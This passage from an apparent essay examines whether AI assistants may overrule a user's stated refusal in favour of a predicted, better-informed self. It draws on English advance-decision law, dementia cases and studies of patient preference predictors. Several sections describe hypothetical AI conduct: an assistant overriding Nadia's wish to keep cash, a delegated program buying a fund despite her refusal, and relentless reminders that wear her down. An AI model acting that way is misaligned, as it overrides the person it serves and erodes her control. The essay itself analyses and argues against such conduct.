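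That rule about unforeseen circumstances reintroduces a little idealization, since it depends on what the patient would have decided with information she lacked. The rule makes sense if, for example, someone has since invented a painless cure. But a doctor could also argue that the patient never foresaw how much her later self would want treatment, and wouldn't have refused it if she had. Ruck Keene thinks this argument comes "perilously close" to replacing autonomy with paternalism. If this argument generally succeeded, a refusal would bind only patients who never changed their minds, who are the ones who least need it to be binding.

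An expiry date on a form can put a refusal at risk even if the patient never reconsidered it. XB, a man with motor neurone disease, wanted doctors to stop life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. He communicated his decision by moving his eyes, and other people recorded it on a form from the internet, where someone entered a date in a box marked "valid until". By the time the case reached court, that date was days away and XB could no longer make a new decision. The judge upheld his refusal only because a professional was found to have filled in the box without asking XB. If a company made its users' opt-outs expire every two years, perhaps as a precaution, it would cancel the refusals of people who could no longer renew them.

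### Changing one's mind without capacity

The hardest question under the Act is whether people can undo a refusal by what they do after losing capacity. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, called for clearer law on this. The Court of Protection then gave an answer in *Re PW* (2021).

PW, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, had been a Jehovah's Witness for most of her adult life and had signed a refusal of blood in 2001. She was now bleeding internally from a tumour, and Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* reports evidence that a transfusion and surgery could give her another five to ten years. Mr Justice Poole held that conduct before or after the loss of capacity can invalidate a refusal, and that words count as conduct. He added that judges shouldn't strain to find an inconsistency, but he found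 that PW's refusal was no longer valid.

Kitzinger (2025), who observes hearings in the Court of Protection, describes how a district judge applied the same rule to a 90-year-old woman with dementia. In 2023, she had signed a document refusing any treatment that required going into hospital, even if her life was at risk. She later went into hospital, once after her daughter persuaded her, and said that whether she went again would be up to the nurses. The judge ruled the document invalid.

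The judge had good reasons to distrust the form. According to the daughter, her mother had been agitated, had refused to let the visiting nurse read the form back to her, and had signed it so that the nurse would leave. The neighbour who signed as a witness hadn't seen her sign. So the case may show only that the woman never really made the decision on the form. But the ruling also relied on the woman's later behaviour, and this worries Kitzinger, who has an advance decision of her own. She wants the decisions she makes now to override whatever she may say after losing capacity, and thinks the law is against her.

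A reader replied with a story about her mother, who had refused hospital treatment in writing because she feared overtreatment in old age. As her dementia advanced, the mother became unusually compliant and agreed when a doctor suggested hospital. When her daughter reminded her of what she had written and asked what she thought now, she immediately took back her agreement. If nobody had asked, her compliance might have looked like a change of mind.

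English law lets people refuse treatment in advance but doesn't let them decide in advance what will count as changing their mind. In a 2012 case, a woman with severe anorexia had signed a document saying that if she seemed to act against her directive, nobody should view this as a change of decision. The judge rejected the document mainly because he doubted that she had capacity when she signed it, but he said he would have held that clause invalid in any event. Ruck Keene explains that such a clause would conflict with the rule on inconsistent conduct.

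### Will, preferences and the United Nations

The UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to stop basing decisions for disabled adults on their best interests. In its first general comment, published in 2014, it said that if nobody can determine what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". The committee also thinks a person's directive, not an assessment of mental capacity, should determine when the directive takes effect.

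Governments and doctors have disputed this. Canada reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances, and Australia declared that it reads the Convention as allowing it as a last resort. Some psychiatrists have objected that the committee's approach could leave very ill people without treatment they need.

The phrase also leaves open what to do when a person's will and preferences conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes will (a person's deep and fairly stable commitments) from preferences (what they are inclined towards now), and thinks the will should usually prevail. His view is close to Enoch's idea of nonalienation. Someone who shared it would favour PW's refusal of 2001 if her faith was still part of her will, while someone who gave priority to present preferences would point to her later words. Both could sincerely say that they were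 offering the best interpretation of what she wanted.

The committee's standard is still an improvement on the test in Saikewicz's case, because it requires evidence from the actual person and doesn't involve imagining them with abilities they have never had. But somebody has to interpret that evidence, so the standard doesn't avoid the problem Nadia had with her assistant's model of her.

### Margo

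Philosophers usually discuss this conflict through the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment to go on enjoying her life.

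Dworkin thinks we should follow the directive, and *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) sets out his two arguments. In the first, about autonomy, he says we respect people's choices because people have a capacity to shape their lives according to their own character and values. He rejects the view that we should respect their choices because they usually know best what is good for them, since we also respect the choices of smokers, who often know they are acting against their own interests. On his view, Margo last used her capacity to shape her life when she wrote the directive, and has since lost it.

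His other argument is about Margo's good. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life better as a whole. Margo still has critical interests although she can no longer think about them. If she believed that spending her last years with dementia would spoil her life, then treating her would harm her, however cheerful she is.

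Rebecca Dresser argues for the Margo who exists now. Many people live without a plan for their life as a whole, so Dworkin's distinction may not describe most patients well. The earlier Margo also didn't know what living with dementia would be like or what treatments would exist. Agnieszka Jaworska adds that people with quite advanced dementia can still value things, even though they may need help to act on their values.

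Carter defends a middle position, that directives should count but other people may set one aside if it no longer reflects the patient's settled disposition. To check, they should imagine Margo as she is now, but able to reflect on her directive. Carter thinks she would be much more likely to reject the directive than her present life, since she is content every day.

This Margo resembles the imaginary Saikewicz, who could understand his situation but still had to live with his disability. Carter concedes that a Margo who could reflect might start to worry about the shape of her life again, but thinks this doesn't matter because the actual Margo shows no sign of it. But if Margo could reflect on her directive, she would understand why she wrote it and might find the reasons as convincing as before. Carter can exclude this result only by giving her the ability to reflect while ignoring one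 of the conclusions she might reach.

Carter's other argument, from non-domination, is more persuasive. On this view, people are free if they aren't exposed to someone else's arbitrary will. Others may interfere with a person if they follow that person's own understanding of her interests. Patients who can't make their own decisions are very vulnerable to domination, and a directive protects them because they can use it to tell decision-makers in advance what they care about. Directives work best if they include reasons. Suppose Margo refused resuscitation because she didn't want to live with dementia, and also because it would probably break her ribs and fail. Her happiness undermines her first reason but not her dislike of pain, so the refusal should stand.

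If doctors can set a defeasible directive aside whenever they judge that the patient's disposition has changed, the patient is again exposed to the judgement the directive was supposed to restrain. A bank's software would be worse at judging this than a doctor at the bedside, because the bank has fees to earn.

Even so, it is very hard to accept that doctors should let Margo die while she is happily painting. Dworkin is probably right that she can be harmed in ways she can't feel, but ending a life she enjoys would also harm her. The best case for defeasible directives comes from examples like hers, where following the earlier instruction would take nearly everything from the later person.

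### Nadia's old refusal and her new yes

Nadia's case is easier in this respect, because keeping her money in cash would take very little from the woman she has become, as long as someone pays for her care. So a rule that let doctors save Margo would not let the assistant ignore Nadia's refusal.

If she had capacity when she said yes, her yes would replace her refusal, just as a capable patient can accept a treatment they once refused in writing. Without capacity, it is at most evidence that the refusal is no longer her fixed decision, and weak evidence, because she says yes to most things. The assistant could check by asking whether it should leave everything as it is. If she says yes to that too, she hasn't changed her mind. If she had instead asked for help with money for months, on good days and bad, and become upset when the assistant told her to decide for herself, there would be some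 reason to think she had given up the old instruction, and holding her to it would be unkind.

Her refusal also differs from PW's in what it requires of other people. Doctors can follow a refusal of blood by not transfusing, even when the patient is unconscious. Nadia told the assistant to go by her word and not by its model of her. Once she can no longer say anything useful about money, her instruction still rules out the model but doesn't specify what to use instead. Substituted judgment would again rely on a model of what she would want.

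She could have solved this by choosing a fallback standard, the rule a system follows for a person who has refused idealization. For example, she could have told the assistant to keep to her last clear instruction and ask her sister about anything new. If she left no such rule, others have to work out which situations she meant her refusal to cover. She refused during an argument about whether the assistant could overrule her while she was able to answer, and she may not have considered a time when she couldn't. That is a reason to give new decisions to a person with legal authority over her affairs, but not to reverse her decision about cash, which she made while she was still able to.

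### Asking in advance to be overruled

Some people want the opposite of what Nadia wanted. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that when manic, she will feel wonderful, spend her savings and refuse medication. While well, she may write a self-binding directive telling her doctors to treat her at the first signs of mania, even if she objects. People also call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who wanted to hear the sirens and told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release.

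Many of the people self-binding directives are meant for support them. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder endorsed the directives, 12% rejected them and the rest were ambivalent. Most supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. Those who rejected them had practical worries, thought that what they say when unwell is still valid, or feared for their human rights. The survey shows that people can sincerely want others to overrule them, but it doesn't show how they would feel afterwards.

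The law in England and Wales doesn't make such directives binding. Patients can refuse treatment in advance, but they can't demand it. Refusals are weaker in psychiatry, because doctors can give detained patients many treatments for mental disorder despite an advance refusal. Doctors can override an advance refusal of electroconvulsive therapy only in some emergencies. King's College London criticized this inequality between physical and mental illness when it argued for reform.

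The Mental Health Act 2025, which takes effect in stages, provides for advance choice documents, in which people set out what they want if they become seriously unwell. NHS Providers explains that clinicians will have to "have regard" to these documents and give a reason if they don't follow them. In Wales, the Act's provisions on *Help and information for patients* require health boards to arrange help for people who want to make one. A patient can use the document to ask for early treatment even if she later objects. Her doctors must consider the request, but the document doesn't oblige them to treat her or give them any new power to detain her.

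Self-binding matters to Nadia's case because it shows that idealizing someone is different from overriding them without permission. Suppose doctors treat the manic woman over her protests, as she wants when she is well. They are putting a calmer, better-reasoning version of her ahead of the one in front of them, as Nadia's assistant would have done. But this woman actually was that calmer person when she signed the directive. The doctors are therefore relying on a decision she made, whereas Nadia's assistant had only its prediction of what Nadia would decide.

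Someone who thinks Nadia's refusal is decisive can still think idealization is sometimes acceptable. Nadia had the authority to forbid it because the decisions were hers, and other people have the same authority to permit it for their own decisions. Nadia could also do both, by forbidding the assistant to act for a better-informed Nadia but telling it, in a small Ulysses contract, to hold any transfer she orders after midnight.

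Taylor's view of consent implies that permission needs more safeguards than refusal, and this kind of permission also gives someone else power over a person who may later protest. A signature can mean very little, as it did for the woman who signed a form to get a nurse out of her house. A customer who taps "accept" to get past a screen has given an assistant even less authority to overrule her.

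It also matters when she can withdraw the permission. Ulysses had to stay tied up until the ship had passed the sirens, but he had chosen the danger and knew roughly how long it would last. A general instruction to "do what I would want on reflection" has no such limits. If a customer with capacity gives that instruction in January and withdraws it in June, the assistant can't reasonably dismiss her withdrawal as the kind of impulse Ulysses had himself tied up to resist. She has the same authority as she did in January, and she now has five months' experience of what she agreed to.

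## How well wishes can be predicted, and whether people want the predictions used

When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, someone else often has to guess what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have measured how often relatives guess correctly and, more recently, how often software does. Nadia's assistant makes a similar guess when it predicts what she would choose after a month of study, so this research gives some idea of how far to trust its prediction.

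### How often relatives guess right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who can't. Researchers described imaginary medical situations to patients and asked which treatments they would want. In one situation, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, can't breathe without a machine, and probably won't wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops. Each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

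Surrogates whom the patients had picked predicted their wishes no better than next of kin did, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve the predictions. Discussion may help more than that second finding suggests, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists studies with a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, and in at least two of them, surrogates predicted better if they had discussed the patient's preferences or heard the patient talk about their values.

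These percentages can also overstate how well anyone can predict an unusual refusal. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, mainly because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Five patients didn't, and the surrogates identified only one of them. A rule that always predicted "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time and missed all five. Across the study's four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time. But on a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, they scored between −0.02 and 0.18.

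### From surveys to digital twins

If relatives often guess wrong, a statistical rule might do as well. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers as the 2006 review, tested a very simple one based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same cases. The researchers think both figures were higher than the 68% in the 2006 review because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

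In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version called the patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to find out how treatment preferences vary with things like age, education and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for it. The prediction could inform a discussion between doctors and surrogates, be a weak default that applied unless a surrogate objected, or be a strong default that doctors would follow unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

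Critics objected that a patient is more than a set of demographic facts. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaire answers, and the patient's choices in games that involve difficult trade-offs. Doctors and relatives could consult the resulting "digital psychological twin" about treatment. The researchers had not tested such a system on medical choices, but argued that it was feasible, partly because language models could already predict things like film ratings.

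In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built a working prototype using a different kind of machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their own partners did, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6%.

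That may be only slightly better than predicting "yes" for everyone. In Meier, Vilpert and colleagues' *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2023), 65.2% of a sample from the Swiss part of the same survey wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar among the prototype's participants, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time.

A higher figure, 85%, comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They gave language models interviews with 1,052 people about their lives and had the models answer a general social survey as each person would. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, explain that the models matched participants' answers about 85% as often as participants matched their own answers two weeks apart.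 So if people repeated 80% of their answers, a model would match 68% of their answers. Earp and colleagues sometimes call this "85% accuracy", which makes the models sound more accurate than the surrogates, at 68%, when the two may be close. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

| Predictor | Reported result | What the prediction was checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates | 68% | Patients' answers about imaginary medical situations |
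| Simple population rule | 78.5%, against 78.4% for surrogates | Patients' answers in a selection of the same situations |
| Swiss prototype | Up to 70.6% | Participants' survey answers about wanting CPR |
| Interview-based simulation | About 85% of people's own consistency | Participants' answers to a general social survey |
| Model trained on a patient's own writings | No result in the 2024 proposal | Nothing yet |

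### Predicting an answer is not predicting a reflective wish

All these results compare predictions with answers that people gave. They don't show how well anyone can predict what people would want after learning more or thinking longer, which is what Nadia's assistant says it can do.

Meier and colleagues asked 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over how likely a 70-year-old was to survive and leave hospital after receiving CPR outside a hospital. The actual rate in Switzerland is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the lowest option, 0–25%. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR for themselves, after adjusting for differences such as age, education and health.

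This is only a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of CPR may have read more about it. But in several earlier studies, most patients said they didn't want CPR after researchers told them the odds. Many people who say yes in surveys may therefore do so because they are mistaken about their chances. A model that predicted every survey answer perfectly would reproduce that mistake, much as a model that perfectly predicted Fred's request would answer "box A".

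On a rough calculation from the Swiss figures, about half of those who knew the odds would still want CPR, so a designer couldn't correct the predictions just by changing every "yes" to "no".

Some people who propose these predictors don't want them to reproduce a patient's answers. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues chose the patient's values. They say doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous medicine just because a morbid fear of needles would have stopped the patient from agreeing to it.

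This is close to Enoch's view of the unconscious patient who is afraid of needles, and it is a reasonable aim. But it conflicts with how predictors are usually tested, which is by comparing their predictions with people's answers to a questionnaire. Suppose a man values his life far more than he minds needles, but said on the questionnaire that he would refuse the medicine. If a model correctly inferred his priorities and predicted that he should have the medicine, the test would count the prediction as wrong. A model that failed to detect those priorities and predicted his refusal would score better.

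The more ambitious kind of prediction is hard to test. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity whether the prediction is right, and that patients who recover may have been changed by the illness. They suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they regain it. People's wishes also change for other reasons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

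Some of the same researchers have proposed a "digital life model", which would help a capable adult anticipate how they might later judge a decision. Nadia's assistant offered her something similar. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp note in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) that people are bad at forecasting their own future preferences, so checking such a model against their forecasts would be circular. They suggest first testing it on less serious matters, such as how people react to exam results.

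But people can be glad about a decision later without having been willing to make it. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that a decision can shape the preferences people later use to judge it, as could happen if Nadia got used to owning shares.

Researchers could test some predictions about reflection more directly. They could predict what people would say about CPR after learning the survival rate, then tell them the rate and ask. They could also predict what savers would choose after a month of investing lessons, then give them the lessons and see. These tests would provide much better evidence than any of the accuracy figures above. Each test would still cover only one way of reflecting, and the two simulated Nadias reached opposite conclusions after reading the same books in a different order.

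### When the prediction and the person disagree

Even a predictor that is usually right can be usually wrong when it contradicts someone. Suppose that what people say matches what they would want on reflection 85% of the time, and that a predictor identifies their reflective wish 70% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and the 85% has nothing to do with the interview study. Suppose also that every choice has two options and that the predictor's mistakes are independent of the person's. In 1,000 choices, we would expect the following:

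| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's word right | 595 | 255 |
| Person's word wrong | 105 | 45 |

The person and the predictor disagree in 255 + 105 = 360 cases, and the predictor is right in 105 of them, or about 29%. A company that overruled its customers whenever its 70% accurate predictor disagreed with them would therefore be wrong in about 71% of those cases.

A predictor that had learned from the person's own words would probably share many of their misconceptions, so its mistakes wouldn't be independent of theirs. Suppose that in 1,000 cases with two options each, the person is right in 850 and the predictor in 700. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right in 595 cases. If both were right in 650 instead, they would disagree in 250, and the predictor would be right in 50 of those, or 20%. When there are two options, a predictor is right in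 most disagreements only if it is more accurate than the person overall.

That could happen on a subject where what people said matched their reflective wishes only 60% of the time. The same 70% predictor would then be right in about 61% of disagreements, if its mistakes were independent of people's own. Investing might be such a subject. But a company would have to measure both accuracy rates for that kind of decision, and the studies above measured neither, because they used people's answers as the standard of accuracy.

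The calculation counts against using a predictor to contradict someone who has just said what she wants, but not against using it for patients who can't speak and have left no instructions. For those patients, a 70% chance of being right may be the best anyone can do.

If the assistant became 95% accurate while Nadia's word remained 85% accurate, it would be right in about 77% of their disagreements, again assuming independent mistakes. The case for following her word would then rest on her right to decide. Wilkinson and colleagues, who all helped to propose the personalized predictor, say that on the standard ethical and legal view, overruling a capable adult who refuses treatment isn't justified even if she will certainly regret refusing. Some philosophers disagree, and Wilkinson and colleagues leave more room for overruling adolescents.

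Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant drew wide attention in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. A good predictor might have foreseen this. But they suggest that being allowed to refuse may have given her the space to reconsider, and that forcing treatment on her might have hardened her opposition.

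### What patients and their families want

Patients differ greatly in how strictly they want others to follow their instructions. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that instruction if it was in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway.

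No single rule would suit all of these patients, since 39% wanted their directives followed strictly and 31% wanted others to be free to depart from them. The patients were also thinking about doctors and relatives, and may not have wanted to give software the same freedom.

Newer evidence on a related question is just as mixed. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies of how many patients would prefer a surrogate to decide for them. The average was 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 90%. One study found only 2%, and without it the average rose to 71%. A hospital couldn't confidently choose a default from these figures, but it could ask each patient.

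Predictors seem fairly popular. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* says that earlier research found strong support among patients, and reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Some interviewees worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

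Many of these surrogates also thought that they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. If a patient has refused to let anyone model her, but the hospital asks only her son and he finds a prediction comforting, her refusal may have no effect.

Earp and colleagues' 2024 proposal cites a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. This suggests that many people care more about getting the treatment they would choose than about who chooses it. But some might have answered differently if they had also heard about the weaknesses of predictors. Even if the finding is right, about a fifth of patients would still put their families first, and high average support doesn't give anyone permission to model those patients.

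### Whether a good prediction respects autonomy

Funer and Hempeler argue that even a very accurate prediction is a poorer basis for a decision than an advance directive. One reason is that a directive is direct evidence of a preference someone actually formed, while a prediction is an inference. The other, which they take from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, is that writing a directive is an act as well as evidence. A patient who refuses dialysis in writing has made a decision about it, which she hasn't done if a model only predicts that she would refuse.

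Dworkin drew the same distinction between real and hypothetical contracts, and it seems right. But Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may help when a patient has left no guidance. They mainly want researchers to put as much effort into helping people make their own decisions in advance as into predictors.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalized predictors have little use even then. If a patient's messages contain something relevant about treatment, doctors and relatives can read them. Training a model on the messages loses information about when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether she was joking. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training while still sounding like the patient. Her relatives would then have no easy way to tell a well-founded prediction from a guess.

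She would instead use AI to search a patient's records and show relatives the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. This would suit patients who object to a machine constructing a version of them, but not those who object to a machine reading their private messages, because the search has to read them too.

Marchegiani's dilemma may be too simple, since a hundred small remarks might together suggest something about a patient that no single one does. A model might detect such a pattern when a tired relative wouldn't. But relatives would also find this kind of prediction the hardest to check.

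In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues compare predictors with the current practice of relying on human surrogates, who are often wrong, find the decisions distressing, and may not understand the patient's reasons either. Knowing that a grandfather would refuse treatment in a particular situation is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could give reasons for its predictions, such as an email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke.

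The comparison with relatives is fair, and it answers critics who demand certainty. The email is less helpful to their case, because Marchegiani's search would find it and show it to the family. Their reply is also about patients who can no longer decide. Nadia still can, so the fact that a relative would guess her wishes no better than the assistant is no reason to let the assistant contradict her.

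### Consent to being modelled

Some patients may accept a treatment but object to how others worked out that they wanted it. Mainz raised this objection to the original predictor, and it applies to the personalized one too. For instance, a patient might not want anyone to infer her wishes from her social media posts, even if the inference is correct.

Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 that using the predictor should be voluntary whenever possible. They said hospitals should ask people in advance whether they want it, which data it may use, and how much weight it should have against the views of relatives. Anyone who strongly objects could decline. In a 2026 reply, they added that hospitals should at first use the predictor only to support human decisions, and only with explicit consent from the patient or a proxy for each type of data.

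Someone who clearly objected while she had capacity would be fairly well protected under these proposals. It is less clear how they would treat someone who was never asked. In 2024, Earp and colleagues listed four options for such patients: get consent from a surrogate, use only public information, go ahead without consent, or don't use the predictor. They took no position on which was right. In 2026, they again said that people should ideally give permission beforehand, and mentioned surrogate consent and public information as alternatives.

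In their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues also say that the model could predict how patients would want others to make decisions for them, though they admit that nobody yet knows whether it could do so accurately. If a patient objected to being modelled, this approach would require building a model of her to discover her objection. It would also replace her actual refusal with a predicted one, as the first position does.

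### Letting people correct the prediction

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using the predictor earlier, while the person can still answer. It would fill in a draft advance directive, which the person could edit and approve, with her family's help if she wanted it. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea and mention a similar proposal for an AI-assisted living will.

The prediction is only a suggestion until the person approves the draft. After that, the directive is her own decision, which is what Funer and Hempeler want. Her corrections would show how often the model was wrong about her. A draft might also help people who would never start with a blank form. Earp and colleagues note that decades of efforts to promote advance care planning have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning makes patients more likely to receive care that matches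 their goals.

The software would still have to model the person to write the draft, so it would need her permission first. People might also approve whatever it writes. Most of the American employees whose companies enrolled them in a pension plan stayed in it, and a tired patient might likewise accept thirty prefilled answers.

The software should probably ask for the person's own answer before showing its prediction. If the two differed, it could explain why. For example, it could tell someone who wants CPR that fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds in Switzerland survive CPR given outside hospital, and then let her answer again.

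## How an AI system can let a person refuse

A patient who corrects a draft directive settles each question before anyone acts on the software's prediction. A user can't do this with an assistant that manages their money, because it makes too many small decisions, some of which nobody will have foreseen. Its designer therefore has to give users a general way to refuse idealization and decide what the assistant does for those who refuse.

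### Opting in or opting out

An assistant can idealize people's preferences unless they opt out, or go by what they say unless they opt in to idealization. The choice matters because most people keep the default, as enrolment in American pension plans showed. If a company idealizes by default and only 3% of its users object, it can't conclude that the other 97% agree.

Someone who thinks the refusal should itself be idealized will favour an opt-out, and will treat each objection as a clue to what the user would want on reflection. If actual refusals are decisive, an opt-in fits better, because only Nadia can give the system authority to overrule her, and she doesn't give it by failing to find the opt-out menu. If the weight of a refusal depends on what it protects, the default could be an opt-out for correcting obvious typing errors and an opt-in for anything that touches savings, health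 or religion.

The drawback of an opt-in is that some people would welcome being overruled now and then but will never get round to allowing it, like the employees who planned to save more and didn't. The assistant can reduce this problem by asking every new user once, with no answer already selected. Tom will still pick any answer that dismisses the message, so the setting has to be easy to find and change later.

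None of this applies to filling gaps. Nobody needs to opt in before an assistant chooses an airline.

### What the refusal covers

Nadia could object to the profile, to the better-informed self that the assistant builds from it, or to the assistant acting for that self against what she says she wants. With a single button, she couldn't indicate which of these she objects to. With three separate switches, only four of the eight combinations would make sense, because the assistant can't act for the better-informed self without building it, and can't build it without a profile.

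| The user refuses | Keeps a profile | Predicts what she would want after study | Acts on that prediction against her word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only being overruled | Yes | Yes | No |
| The better-informed self | Yes | No | No |
| Any profile | No | No | No |

The option in the last row is the most awkward for someone who wants to idealize the refusal, because it removes everything the assistant could use to do so. It is also awkward for a designer who wants to measure how deep each refusal goes. If refusals are decisive, users can choose any option in the table.

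The profile switch could offer finer control. Funer and Hempeler point out that a personalized predictor could weight each source of data as the patient wants. Nadia might allow her bank statements and give her messages a weight of zero. The zero weight would have little effect if the company had already trained the model on her messages, so the company would have to remove what the model learned from them or retrain it without them.

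The designer also has to choose how many decisions a refusal covers. If refusals are treated as evidence, there is a reason to keep them narrow, because the assistant can then make a fresh estimate for each new case. If refusals are decisive, they should extend as far as the user meant them to. If their force depends on what they protect, Miriam's covers almost everything and Tom's may cover one parking payment. A menu could offer "this decision", "this account" and "everything". "Decisions like this one" would be a worse option, because the assistant would have to judge which decisions are alike and could draw the line wherever suited its predictions. When a case is near the boundary, the assistant should assume the refusal applies and ask, because an unnecessary question is a smaller mistake than overruling someone who had refused.

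### Recording a refusal and changing it

If a refusal is an act and not just evidence of a preference, the record should include the user's own words, the date, what the assistant had just told her, and which decisions she meant. If the record held only a number, such as "desire for control: 0.8", the assistant would revise it whenever it learned more about her, and her refusal could gradually lose its effect without her changing her mind.

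The assistant can read the refusal back once, in concrete terms. It might tell Nadia that it will leave her savings in cash even when it predicts she would choose otherwise after studying the matter, and ask whether that is what she meant. This checks for misunderstanding and shouldn't become a test of whether her reasons are good. The refusal should take effect before she answers. It also shouldn't expire, since XB nearly lost his advance decision because of an expiry date.

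Withdrawing a refusal gives the assistant permission, which on Taylor's view of consent requires more information than refusing does. So Nadia should be able to refuse, or take back permission she has given, with one tap. Before she ends a refusal, the assistant should show her how often its predictions have been wrong and how she could reverse a transfer. Refusing is deliberately easier than accepting, because someone who accepts by mistake may find that her money has moved, while someone who refuses by mistake still gets what she asked for.

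The record also has to reach any other system that works on the account. Suppose the assistant hands Nadia's tax planning to a separate program but doesn't pass on her refusal, and the program buys the fund. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports a new rule against this kind of evasion in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Under the rule, models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

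### How often the assistant may argue

Like Bob's doctor, Nadia's assistant can say that it disagrees. But software never gets tired of asking.

Suppose each reminder about the index fund has a 2% chance of reaching Nadia when she is distracted or fed up enough to say yes. If the assistant asks once a year, she has a 2% chance of giving in that year. If it asks every week, and her moods are independent from week to week, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If it asks every day, she is almost certain to give in. The assistant stops asking only if she agrees, so she cannot end the reminders by refusing.

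One remedy is to count a "yes" only if she repeats it the next day. With weekly reminders, that would cut the yearly chance of an accidental agreement from 65% to about 2%, if her mood on the second day is independent of her mood on the first. A simpler remedy is to let her decide how often she is reminded.

Someone who thinks refusals should be idealized has no obvious reason to limit the reminders, as long as a better-informed Nadia would be glad of them. On the second position, the limit protects Nadia's last word, because having it does little for her if she must defend it every morning. The third position allows one more attempt when a refusal looks shallow, so the assistant might ask Tom again on a dry day. In each case, the assistant should still tell people promptly about facts that affect what they asked for. For example, it should tell Nadia immediately if her bank is about to close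 her account, but if it has only become more confident about shares, it can wait for the next occasion she has agreed to.

### The fallback standard

When a person refuses to be idealized, the assistant can no longer base decisions on what she would want on reflection, but it still has to do things like pay her rent. It therefore needs a fallback standard. The obvious candidates are to follow her literal instructions, to pursue the goals she has stated, and to ask her each time. All of them require some interpretation, and a careless designer can reintroduce idealization there.

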